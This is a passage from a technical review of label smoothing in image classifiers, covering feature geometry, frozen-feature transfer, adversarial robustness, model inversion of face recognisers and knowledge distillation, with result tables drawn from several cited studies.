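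The exception was the aircraft, whose families look much alike. Smoothing barely separated their class averages, whose average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) fell only from 0.78 to 0.77, compared with a fall from 0.58 to 0.21 on CIFAR-10. This left little new space between the classes for unknown aircraft to fall into.

The one-hot baseline in these tests used no regulariser, not even weight decay, which most training recipes include. Weight decay alone performed about as well as label smoothing or better in every row. When Rabin and colleagues combined weight decay with CutMix on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.89, and adding label smoothing raised it only to 0.90 in a single run.

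## Internal features and their reuse on new tasks

The open-set tests relied on distances between penultimate-layer features. Label smoothing changes how a network arranges these features, which also matters for reusing a trained network on a different task.

### Class weights as templates

A network's last layer computes each logit as a dot product, z(k) = x · w(k), where x is the image's feature vector and w(k) holds the weights for class k. (Adding a constant 1 to x lets w(k) include the bias.) Müller and colleagues regard w(k) as a template for class k, because the dot product is tied to the distance between the two vectors:

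‖x − w(k)‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x · w(k) + ‖w(k)‖²

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, and ‖w(k)‖² usually varies little between classes. A high logit therefore means that the image lies close to that class's template. For the correct class y and any wrong class k,

z(y) − z(k) ≈ ½ [‖x − w(k)‖² − ‖x − w(y)‖²]

With a thousand classes and ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every wrong logit by 9.1. The squared distance from an image to each wrong template is then 18.2 greater than the squared distance to the correct one, so all 999 wrong templates are equally far from the image. One-hot training sets no such gap, so the wrong logits can differ widely from one another.

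Suppose a network gives a photograph of a tabby cat a probability of 0.001 for "tiger cat" and 0.00000001 for "fire engine". The one-hot gradient on a wrong logit is p(k), so training lowers the tiger cat logit a little and hardly changes the fire engine logit. The smoothed gradient is p(k) − 0.0001, so training lowers the tiger cat logit but raises the fire engine logit. A perfect fit to the smoothed labels would make the two logits equal, erasing the information that a tabby looks more like a tiger cat than like a fire engine.

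### Projecting features onto a plane

An Inception-v4 feature vector has 1,536 numbers, too many to plot. Müller and colleagues therefore chose three classes at a time, found the plane through their three templates, and projected the features of images from those classes onto it. The plane contains the directions from each template to the other two, so the projection keeps only the part of the features that determines the network's choice among the three classes.

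In an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with one-hot targets, the features of airplanes, automobiles and birds formed three broad clusters. With smoothing at ε = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and formed a regular triangle. The two networks were almost equally accurate, so smoothing can rearrange the features without improving the predictions.

The beaver, dolphin and otter classes in CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Here, the features learned from one-hot labels spread over a much larger scale, as expected when nothing limits the logits. The clusters learned with label smoothing were looser on validation images than on training images. One class that was very compact in training spread towards the centre of the triangle on validation images, which helps explain how a network with tight training clusters can still express a range of confidences.

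The most telling plot shows two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, with an unrelated one, the tench (a freshwater fish). With one-hot targets, the two poodle clusters lay close together, and there was a continuous range between the poodles and the tench, so one could in principle tell how much a particular poodle photograph resembled a tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc, because smoothing pulls every poodle to the same distance from the tench template. The differences in resemblance had almost disappeared, which matters for distillation because the student network learns from those differences.

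These plots cover four hand-picked sets of three classes, so they illustrate the geometry but don't measure how common or how strong the effect is.

### Transfer with frozen features

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one dataset, usually ImageNet, for another task. The approach that takes the least compute is to freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on its penultimate-layer features for the new images. Full fine-tuning instead continues training all the network's weights on the new task.

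*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 convolutional networks on 12 new datasets. When all the networks were trained with the same settings, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the new datasets using frozen features. For networks that others had published, the correlation was 0.37 because of differences in the training settings.

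They traced the problem to four choices in the Inception recipe: label smoothing, dropout, an auxiliary classifier, and the lack of a scale parameter in batch normalisation. Together, these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point but reduced average transfer accuracy by about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, because on most datasets the best checkpoint without these regularisers beat every checkpoint with them. Some regularisation did help transfer, since removing weight decay made it much worse on all but one dataset.

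The experiment changed the four settings one after another, so it measured the effect of smoothing only in combination with dropout and the auxiliary classifier. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of smoothing. They tuned each of nine losses on held-out images, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each loss, and tested the frozen features on eight datasets. They also fine-tuned three networks per loss on the same datasets.

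To measure how tightly the features cluster, they used the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two feature vectors. Class separation compares the average distance between images of the same class with the average distance between all images:

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

If the average distance is 0.3 between images of the same class and 0.6 between all images, R² is 0.5. It reaches 1 when, within each class, all images have features pointing in the same direction.

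The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Cars" has 196 car models, and "Pets" has 37 breeds of cat and dog. The last column gives the average accuracy across all eight datasets after fine-tuning.

| Loss | ImageNet | R² | CIFAR-10, frozen | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 92.4 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 91.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
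| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 91.7 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 77.5 | 0.461 | 91.4 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation in training | 77.8 | 0.517 | 90.5 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 91.0 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Penalty on squared logits | 77.7 | 0.601 | 90.2 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 89.9 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
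| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 82.2 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and cosine softmax computes logits from the angle between the features and each template.

Label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered frozen-feature accuracy on every dataset except Pets. The drop ranged from 0.4 points on a scene dataset to 5.5 on Cars. With Inception-v3 networks, smoothing similarly added 0.2 points on ImageNet but lowered the average over the eight new datasets from 77.0 to 75.5 per cent.

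Label smoothing hurt performance less consistently with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new image by the training images whose features are most similar. With this classifier, smoothing did better than one-hot targets on three of the eight datasets (birds, scenes and pets).

### Several losses with the same side effect

All eight alternatives to one-hot cross-entropy increased class separation, and all but squared error clearly improved ImageNet accuracy. Combining them did not improve accuracy further, which suggests that they work in similar ways. Label smoothing, sigmoid cross-entropy and dropout are especially alike, with frozen-feature accuracies within about 1.5 points of one another on Cars and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Data augmentation, by contrast, improved accuracy with little change in separation, so a classifier can improve without forming tighter clusters.

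Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average transfer accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.93). Nine losses differ in many ways besides separation, but a second experiment varied a single number. Cosine softmax has a temperature that Kornblith and colleagues set before training:

| Temperature | ImageNet | R² | CIFAR-100, frozen | Cars, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 76.5 | 62.9 |
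| 0.03 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 74.9 | 51.8 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 72.2 | 38.6 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 66.5 | 25.7 |

ImageNet accuracy stayed the same from 0.05 to 0.08, while accuracy on Cars fell by 13 points. The network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy had the best features for both new tasks.

A likely reason is that ignoring differences within ImageNet's classes helps a network separate them. For example, a network can recognise a convertible, which is one of ImageNet's classes, without encoding its make. Classifying the images in the Cars dataset requires the details that the features have discarded.

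Pets is an exception that supports this explanation, because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the features already separate most of its classes. Kornblith and colleagues also relearned ImageNet's thousand classes from the frozen features of 40,000 validation images. The features from one-hot training did worst, and features with more class separation did much better. They conclude that the alternative losses overfit to the set of classes rather than to individual training images. This fits their finding that the alternatives usually beat one-hot cross-entropy on altered or unusual images of the same ImageNet classes.

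### How large is the loss?

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison for their alternative, MaxSup. They measured the features of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet's validation images and trained linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 on frozen features.

| Training | Distance within classes | Distance overall | R² | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.331 | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.814 |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 0.472 | 0.461 | 0.746 |
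| MaxSup | 0.300 | 0.596 | 0.497 | 0.810 |
| Penalty on squared logits | 0.314 | 0.791 | 0.602 | 0.724 |

Label smoothing reduced the distance between features of the same class by 23 per cent and the overall distance between features by 21 per cent. The separation of classes relative to the overall distance therefore rose only slightly.

Zhou and colleagues attribute MaxSup's better transfer to the variation it preserves within classes, but their table only partly supports this. The penalty on squared logits preserves more of that variation than MaxSup on validation images, yet its features transfer worst. Class separation, measured by R², doesn't correctly rank the four methods by transfer either, since MaxSup has more separation than label smoothing and still transfers better.

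The drop from 0.814 to 0.746 also overstates how much smoothing reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a second test, Zhou and colleagues searched a wider range of penalties on the linear classifier's weights, and accuracy rose to 91.74 per cent with one-hot pretraining and 90.14 per cent with smoothing. The gap shrank from 6.8 points to 1.6. The first search had evidently missed good settings for both networks, which lowered the smoothed network's accuracy more.

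The better-tuned test still found large losses on other datasets:

| New task | One-hot | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.35 | 71.28 | 73.93 |
| Birds | 70.21 | 64.50 | 67.29 |
| Flowers | 90.96 | 84.84 | 88.84 |
| Food | 72.44 | 67.76 | 70.94 |
| Pets | 92.30 | 91.96 | 92.93 |

The losses on CIFAR-100 and Food are more than twice those that Kornblith and colleagues measured with the same architecture. Stronger smoothing may partly explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues raised ε from 0.1 to 0.2 in their main ImageNet runs, while Kornblith and colleagues kept it near 0.1. The two groups also used different training schedules. Both still found that smoothing hurt transfer, with the smallest loss on Pets.

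### Why full fine-tuning gives a different answer

Fine-tuning removes nearly all of the difference. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the networks that had scored 60.3 and 54.8 per cent on Cars with frozen features, their accuracy rose to 91.3 and 91.2 per cent. Averaged over the eight datasets, accuracy was 0.1 points higher with smoothed pretraining, which is well within the noise.

Smoothed pretraining also did slightly better than one-hot pretraining in a test by Zhou and colleagues on semantic segmentation, the pixel-labelling task from the Cityscapes tests. They pretrained DeiT-Small on ImageNet, built it into a segmentation network and fine-tuned that network on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes. For each class, they divided the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct answer assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it. The average over the classes,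 called the mean intersection over union, was 42.1 per cent with one-hot pretraining, 42.4 with smoothing and 42.8 with MaxSup.

This doesn't contradict the poor result on CIFAR-10. The segmentation test used a vision transformer, whose ImageNet accuracy had risen by 1.7 points with smoothing, while the CIFAR-10 test used a ResNet-50, which had gained only 0.5. The tasks and training methods also differed. With one score per method and no repeated runs, a gain of 0.3 could also be due to chance.

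A linear classifier on frozen features can only reweight those features. If two car models have nearly the same features, it can't separate them reliably, even if their activations differ in an earlier layer. Fine-tuning can change the later layers so that they preserve this difference.

Kornblith and colleagues found evidence that label smoothing leaves the features in earlier layers largely unchanged. They compared networks layer by layer with centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar. Networks trained with different losses were much alike through the first two-thirds of their layers and differed consistently only in the last third. Fine-tuning also changes those late layers the most.

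In their 2018 study, Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks did slightly better without label smoothing, although the effect was much smaller than with frozen features. Pretraining with the regularisers clearly helped only when fine-tuning used them too. The choice of pretraining targets therefore matters little when fine-tuning the whole network. One-hot targets are safer when training small classifiers on stored features, unless the new classes largely overlap with the old ones.

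### Adversarial inputs

The geometry of the features also affects security. An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker usually computes how the loss depends on each pixel, then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss.

Label smoothing can improve accuracy against weak attacks, such as a single gradient step, but it is not a reliable defence. Much of the apparent protection disappears when an attack takes many small steps, starts from several random points or uses a different loss.

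For example, suppose a ten-class network gives an image exactly the smoothed target probabilities for ε = 0.1. An attacker who tries to raise the smoothed loss gets a gradient of p(k) − q′(k) = 0 on every logit, which gives no direction for changing the pixels. An attacker who instead tries to raise a wrong logit above the correct one gets a usable gradient from the same network and image. The smallest alteration to the image that causes an error is the same for both attackers.

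Researchers call this gradient masking. One warning sign is that images altered to fool a different network succeed more often than images made by attacking the network directly. Adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images, is the standard way to gain real resistance.

### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to find out what the training images of a class look like. If the classifier recognises faces, each class is a person, and a successful attack reveals that person's appearance. The attacker adjusts the input of an image generator trained on other faces until the classifier confidently assigns the generated face to the target person.

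*Be Careful What You Smooth For* reports attacks on ResNet-152 networks trained to recognise 530 people from the FaceScrub dataset and 1,000 from CelebA. It compares one-hot targets with ordinary smoothing and with negative smoothing, which sets ε below zero. At ε = −0.05, the target for the correct class is about 1.05 and the others are slightly below zero. No set of probabilities can match these targets, so the gradient keeps raising the correct logit even when the predicted probability of the correct class is close to 1.

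A separate network tested whether each reconstruction depicted the right person. The last column gives the average distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training image, measured in the feature space of another face recogniser.

| Data | ε | Classifier accuracy (%) | Reconstructions recognised (%) | Distance to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 0 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 0.71 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 0.63 |
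| FaceScrub | −0.05 | 91.5 | 14.3 | 1.23 |
| CelebA | 0 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 0.74 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 95.1 | 92.9 | 0.61 |
| CelebA | −0.05 | 83.6 | 26.4 | 1.04 |

Positive smoothing made the reconstructions more faithful, while negative smoothing made most of them unrecognisable but lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. Positive smoothing did the most harm when there were few images per person. With ten per person in FaceScrub, it raised the share of recognised reconstructions from 42.6 to 60.4 per cent.

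Positive smoothing also made the classifiers much more accurate, and a network that has learned the faces better can leak more about them. Some of the extra leakage may therefore come from higher accuracy rather than tighter clusters. But lower accuracy can't explain the effect of negative smoothing, because BiDO, a rival defence, reduced accuracy on FaceScrub further, to 87.1 per cent, and still left 45.4 per cent of reconstructions recognisable.

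A toy example with three classes of points in a plane helps explain the pattern. The attack moved a point until the network was 95 per cent confident that it belonged to the target class. With a network trained on one-hot labels, the point stopped 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With ε = 0.05, it stopped only 0.65 units away, because the smoothed network was that confident only close to its training data. With negative smoothing, the network was highly confident almost everywhere, so the attack succeeded after 53 steps, while the point was still near the decision boundary, and revealed little about the data.

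Negative smoothing may hide some information without removing it, so a better attack might undo much of the protection. When the attack started from the same generator inputs each time, 83.3 per cent of its reconstructions were recognisable with one-hot targets, 85.4 per cent with positive smoothing and 17.1 per cent with negative smoothing. The gradients of the negatively smoothed network kept changing direction between steps, which prevented the search from making steady progress. An attack that uses only the predicted class, and so needs no gradients, worked about equally well against all three kinds of network.

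The results also varied by architecture, though there was only one attack per network. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, negative smoothing reduced the share of recognised reconstructions only from 76.5 to 72.7 per cent.

Positive smoothing can help protect the images that users submit to a network from being reconstructed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, studied networks whose first layers run on a phone or similar device and whose remaining layers run on a server. Someone who intercepts the activations can try to reconstruct the user's image from them. Smoothing at ε = 0.3 made this harder in the late layers of convolutional networks.

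Liu and colleagues explain this by the average squared distance R_c² between an image's activations and the centre of its class. With D activations, the entropy within a class, which limits how much the activations can reveal about an individual image, is at most

(D/2) ln(2πe R_c²/D)

Halving R_c² lowers this limit by 0.35 nats per activation. A lower limit doesn't prove that the entropy falls, but the measured reconstruction errors also suggest that it does. The protection applies only to late layers. In a 152-layer residual network, reconstructions stayed accurate through block 48 and deteriorated sharply at block 49, and smoothing made a clear difference only from about that block onward.

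Tight clusters help an attacker who wants a typical face for a class, because high confidence then indicates that an image is close to the training images. They hinder an attacker who wants one particular photograph, because the activations of all photographs in a class are nearly the same.

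## Smoothed networks as teachers in knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or more accurate. Label smoothing draws the features of each class into a tight cluster. A smoothed network's outputs may therefore lack some of the detail that makes a teacher useful, though researchers disagree about how much this matters.

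### What a teacher's probabilities convey

A trained network assigns some wrong classes higher probabilities than others, while a one-hot label assigns them all zero. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) quotes an example from Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop distillation. A classifier has only a small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student that learns the ratios between these probabilities learns something about how the classes resemble one another.

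Such small probabilities barely affect the loss. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) repeats another of Hinton's examples, in which a network shown a handwritten 2 gives the digit 3 a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the digit 7 a probability of 10⁻⁹. Distillation therefore divides the logits by a temperature T, as temperature scaling does, but in order to magnify the small probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 (*Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, 2025). At T = 3, the two probabilities become about 0.01 and 0.001.

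The usual loss combines the labels with the teacher's softened outputs p_t(T):

loss = (1 − β) H(q, p) + β T² H(p_t(T), p(T))

The weight β balances the two loss terms. Softening shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T², and the T² in the loss compensates. At very high temperatures, the gradient of the second term with respect to logit k approaches β [z(k) − z_t(k)] / K if both networks' logits average zero. Minimizing this term then amounts to minimizing the squared error between the student's and teacher's logits, with every class weighted equally, however improbable it is.

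### Better teachers with worse students

Müller and colleagues noticed on MNIST that label smoothing could make a teacher more accurate but its student less accurate. Their teacher had two layers of 1,200 units and trained on randomly shifted digits, while the student had two layers of 800 and trained on unshifted ones. On the 10,000 test digits, a teacher trained with one-hot labels and dropout had an error of 0.67 per cent, and its student 0.74 per cent. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59 per cent but the student's rose to 0.91 per cent.

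This comparison replaced dropout with smoothing, so either removing dropout or adding smoothing could have made the student worse. There is also only one figure for each setting.

In a cleaner experiment on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 taught an AlexNet with β = 1, so the student trained only on the teacher's outputs. Some teachers were trained on one-hot labels and taught at temperatures from 1 to 16, while others were trained with ε from 0.15 to 0.75 and taught at T = 1. To compare targets of equal softness, Müller and colleagues took the total probability each teacher gave to the wrong classes, averaged it over examples, and multiplied it by K/(K − 1). The result equals ε for a teacher that fits its smoothed targets exactly.

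Every student whose teacher was trained on one-hot labels outperformed an AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels. Students whose teachers were trained on smoothed labels did no better than that AlexNet, and sometimes worse, even though their teachers were more accurate than the one-hot teachers. Each result is an average of five runs.

The result makes sense if the teacher fits its training data almost perfectly. Its output for every training image is then close to the smoothed label, so distillation at T = 1 is nearly the same as training the student with label smoothing and no teacher.

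Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information about individual images smoothing removes. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the training set and passed randomly shifted and flipped copies of each through the network. They then estimated the mutual information between an image's identity and f, the difference between its airplane and dog logits. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If μ(x) is the average of f over the copies of image x, and σ² is the variance around these averages, the estimate is the average over images of

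−[f − μ(x)]² / 2σ² − ln{(1/N) Σ exp(−[f − μ(j)]² / 2σ²)}

where the sum runs over all N = 600 images j. If the logit difference identified every image, the estimate would approach ln 600, or 6.4 nats. If all the images collapsed into two points, it would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is one bit: airplane or dog. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then fell slowly, more so with smoothing, towards a level slightly above ln 2.

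Smaller logits can't explain the fall in the estimate, because multiplying every logit by a constant doesn't change it. For the same reason, raising the temperature can't restore the lost information. But the measurement covers only one pair of classes, dogs and airplanes, and the resemblance between them is probably not the most useful information a teacher can convey.

### The case for compatibility

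Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, base their reply on this last point. They reproduced the plots of poodles and tench and agreed that smoothing erases differences in how much each poodle resembles a tench. But they argue that a student hardly needs this information, since poodles and tench are easy to tell apart. Smoothing also moved the centres of the toy poodle and miniature poodle clusters further apart, which should help students with the harder classes.

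They tested this with ResNet-50 teachers at T = 1 and β = 1, using ε = 0.1. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The results on ImageNet and on 200 bird species are averages of three runs, while those on iNaturalist are from single runs. iNaturalist is a set of wild species with very uneven numbers of images.

| Data | Teacher, one-hot | Teacher, smoothed | Student | Taught by one-hot teacher | Taught by smoothed teacher |
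|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.06 | 76.13 | ResNet-18 | 71.43 | 71.82 |
| ImageNet | 76.06 | 76.13 | ResNet-50 | 76.33 | 77.05 |
| Birds | 79.93 | 81.50 | ResNet-18 | 77.12 | 78.38 |
| Birds | 79.93 | 81.50 | ResNet-50 | 80.91 | 82.36 |
| iNaturalist | 73.73 | 72.90 | ResNet-18 | 67.76 | 67.23 |
| iNaturalist | 73.73 | 72.90 | ResNet-50 | 74.13 | 72.84 |

Smoothed teachers also produced students that were 0.1 points better on product photographs with about 30 per cent wrong labels. The gain was again 0.1 points for a binary network, whose weights and activations take only two values. In German–English translation, the smoothed teacher's student reached a higher BLEU score. On ImageNet, the smoothed teacher's ResNet-18 student stayed ahead by 0.15 to 0.26 points when the one-hot labels were added back into the loss with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

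Shen and colleagues conclude that a teacher's accuracy matters more than whether it was trained with smoothing. Among smoothed teachers of different designs, accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.9 to 79.7 per cent, and their ResNet-18 students' accuracy rose with it, from 70.1 to 72.4 per cent. Teacher accuracy could also explain most of the gain on birds, but it can't explain the gain on ImageNet, where the two ResNet-50 teachers differed by less than 0.1 points and their ResNet-50 students by 0.7.

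On iNaturalist, smoothing lowered the accuracy of both the teachers and their students. In three of the four pairings that Shen and colleagues tried, including two with ResNet-101 teachers, the student lost more accuracy than the teacher did. This suggests that smoothing hurt the students in some way beyond making their teachers less accurate, though single runs can't establish this.

On birds, unlike on CIFAR-10, learning from a smoothed teacher helped the student more than smoothing its own labels did, which is the comparison that matters most for the original claim. A ResNet-50 trained directly on smoothed labels reached 81.50 per cent, and a second ResNet-50 taught by the first for the same number of epochs reached 82.36. This gain of 0.9 points was about the same as the 1.0 points gained with one-hot teachers.

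Their measure of erased information is less convincing. It is meant to capture how much a teacher's probabilities vary among images of the same class. Smoothing lowered it from 0.322 to 0.311 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but longer training with CutMix and no smoothing lowered it further, to 0.300. However, the code in the paper computes only the spread of the correct class's probability, so it measures variation in confidence and leaves out the wrong classes, where the disputed information lies.

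### The effect of temperature

Chandrasegaran and colleagues observed that the two sides had used different temperatures. They trained ResNet-50 teachers with and without smoothing at ε = 0.1 and varied the temperature T, keeping β = 1. Most results are averages of three runs. The last row gives BLEU scores for a Transformer, and the others give top-1 accuracy.

| Data | Student | T = 1, one-hot | T = 1, smoothed | T = 2, one-hot | T = 2, smoothed | T = 3, one-hot | T = 3, smoothed |
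|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 71.55 | 71.62 | 71.35 | 68.43 | 69.57 | 66.57 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.50 | 77.04 | 76.20 | 76.10 | 75.39 | 75.82 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 68.85 | 69.91 | – | – | 68.55 | 58.18 |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 80.17 | 80.95 | 80.81 | 80.43 | 80.79 | 78.20 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 82.90 | 83.74 | 82.53 | 83.38 | 82.09 | 82.14 |
| Birds | MobileNetV2 | 81.14 | 81.73 | 81.90 | 80.61 | 81.26 | 78.96 |
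| Birds | ConvNeXt-T | 86.62 | 86.87 | – | – | 86.55 | 83.64 |
| English–German | Transformer | 24.91 | 25.09 | 23.10 | 23.42 | 22.00 | 22.08 |

At T = 1, the smoothed teacher's student did better in every row. At T = 3 it did worse in five rows, by as much as 10 points for EfficientNet-B0, but stayed level or slightly ahead in the other three. (For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the paper's appendix gives 68.80 and 67.70 in place of 68.43 and 66.57, which makes the drop smaller but doesn't reverse it.)

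With each teacher at its best temperature, as someone choosing between them would use it, smoothing the teacher raised accuracy by half a point or more in three of the seven image tests and changed it by less than 0.25 points in the other four. The best MobileNetV2 student had a one-hot teacher at T = 2. Chandrasegaran and colleagues' advice to combine a smoothed teacher with T = 1 is therefore safe but often gains little.

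They attribute the losses at higher temperatures to "systematic diffusion". Raising T magnifies a smoothed teacher's probabilities for similar classes, such as miniature poodle when the image shows a standard poodle. The student's features for one class then move towards those of the other, which undoes the extra separation that Shen and colleagues found. To measure this movement, they compared each student's class centres at T = 1 and T = 3 for ten breeds of dog and kinds of snake. They measured the distances from each class's centre to those of four similar and twenty dissimilar classes, then divided each distance by their sum.

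The similar classes moved slightly closer. On training images, the average change was 1.5 per cent for the ResNet-18 student and 1.7 per cent for the ResNet-50, although the ResNet-18 lost about four times as much accuracy. On validation images, the changes were 3.0 and 0.8 per cent, which fits the accuracy losses better. The direction of the drift is clear, but these results don't show that it caused the loss of accuracy.

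Most of the damage may come from a simpler process, in which temperature also magnifies the uniform part of a smoothed teacher's output. A teacher that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly on 200 bird species would give the correct class a probability of 0.90. That probability would fall to 0.18 at T = 2 and 0.06 at T = 3, with the rest spread evenly over the 199 wrong species. The real smoothed teacher came close to this at T = 3, where its outputs had an average entropy of 5.12 nats, against a maximum of 5.30. The one-hot teacher's outputs averaged 4.16 nats at the same temperature.

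Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the one-hot teacher a temperature of 5.64, at which its entropy matched the smoothed teacher's 5.12. The smoothed teacher's ResNet-18 student was still worse, with 78.20 per cent against 78.72, and they conclude that softness doesn't adequately explain performance. But the gap had been 2.6 points when both teachers used T = 3, so matching the softness removed about four-fifths of it. For MobileNetV2, the gap shrank from 2.3 points to 0.4.

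The same temperature T softens both the teacher's targets and the student's outputs, so a student that matched the targets exactly would reproduce the teacher's logits at any T. Soft targets therefore don't force the student's predictions to be uncertain, and the harm must come from an imperfect fit. As T rises, errors in the logits of hundreds of irrelevant classes count for more, which leaves a small student less capacity for the few classes that determine its prediction. This would also explain why the ResNet-50 students were harmed less than the smaller ones.

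### What the dispute leaves open

Temperature may explain the MNIST result. That student was trained to match the teacher's logits under a squared error, which is equivalent to distilling in the limit of very high temperature. In the bird experiments at T = 64, close to that limit, the ResNet-18 student scored 67.2 per cent with the smoothed teacher and 73.6 per cent with the one-hot teacher.

Temperature can't explain CIFAR-10, where the smoothed teachers taught at T = 1. Several other differences might:

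- Müller and colleagues used no ε between 0 and 0.15, while the later studies mostly used 0.1.
- CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, few of which are as alike as two breeds of poodle.
- Their teacher classified its training images almost perfectly, which leaves little in its outputs beyond the smoothed labels.

On ImageNet, smoothing erased less of the information about which classes are similar. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged their smoothed teacher's outputs over 1,300 training images of standard poodles. The average probability of "miniature poodle" was at least 100 times that of each of 976 other classes, whereas a perfect fit to the smoothed labels would have made the probabilities of all incorrect classes equal. An experiment at T = 1 that varied ε, the number of similar classes and the teacher's fit one at a time could show which of them matters.

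The form of smoothing may matter too. Chhabra and colleagues report that the most effective teacher they compared was trained with Label Smoothing++, which learns how to divide the smoothed probability among the wrong classes. They also tried replacing the teacher with those learned probabilities, which gave every image of a class the same target. This halved the training time in one test but worked less well than a real teacher, as expected if differences between individual images matter.

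### Smoothing as distillation from a uniform teacher

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) treats label smoothing as a special case of distillation. At T = 1, the distillation target is (1 − β) q(k) + β p_t(k), which is the smoothed target with β in place of ε and the teacher's output p_t in place of the uniform distribution u. The two targets are identical if β = ε and the teacher gives every class a probability of 1/K. Label smoothing is therefore distillation from a teacher that guesses at random, with an accuracy of 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. Yuan and colleagues also argue that distillation works largely as a learned form of smoothing.

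Their evidence is that even poor teachers help. On CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 reached 68.38 per cent accuracy without a teacher and 71.05 per cent with a fully trained ResNet-18 as its teacher. A ResNet-18 trained for one epoch, with only 15 per cent accuracy, still raised the MobileNetV2 to 70.65 per cent. Weaker networks could also improve stronger ones. With the MobileNetV2 as its teacher, a ResNet-18 improved from 75.87 to 77.28 per cent.

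They then built a "virtual teacher" that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99, divides the rest equally among the other classes, and uses a temperature of 20 or more. Its outputs contain no information about which classes are alike. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Network | One-hot | Label smoothing | Virtual teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38 | 69.32 | 70.88 | 71.05 |
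| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34 | 70.83 | 72.09 | 72.05 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.87 | 77.26 | 77.36 | 77.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.15 | 79.07 | 79.22 | 78.84 |

The virtual teacher did about as well as a real one, so much of the gain here seems to come from regularisation. Real teachers still beat it for all four networks on Tiny ImageNet, by 0.06 to 0.26 points. The methods' formulas differ only in what replaces the uniform distribution u, but that difference can change what the methods do.

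Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* that a uniform teacher can't convey which classes are alike or how hard each image is. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, the probabilities of related classes rose and fell together across images, a pattern visible at T = 10 but not at T = 3. To see the effect of difficulty, suppose a student gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on each of two images, with β = 0.5 and T = 1. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.95 on the first image and 0.65 on the second, the gradients on the student's correct logit are −0.375 and −0.225, so the student learns more from the first image, on which the teacher is more confident. Label smoothing with ten classes and ε = 0.1 gives a gradient of −0.31 for both images.

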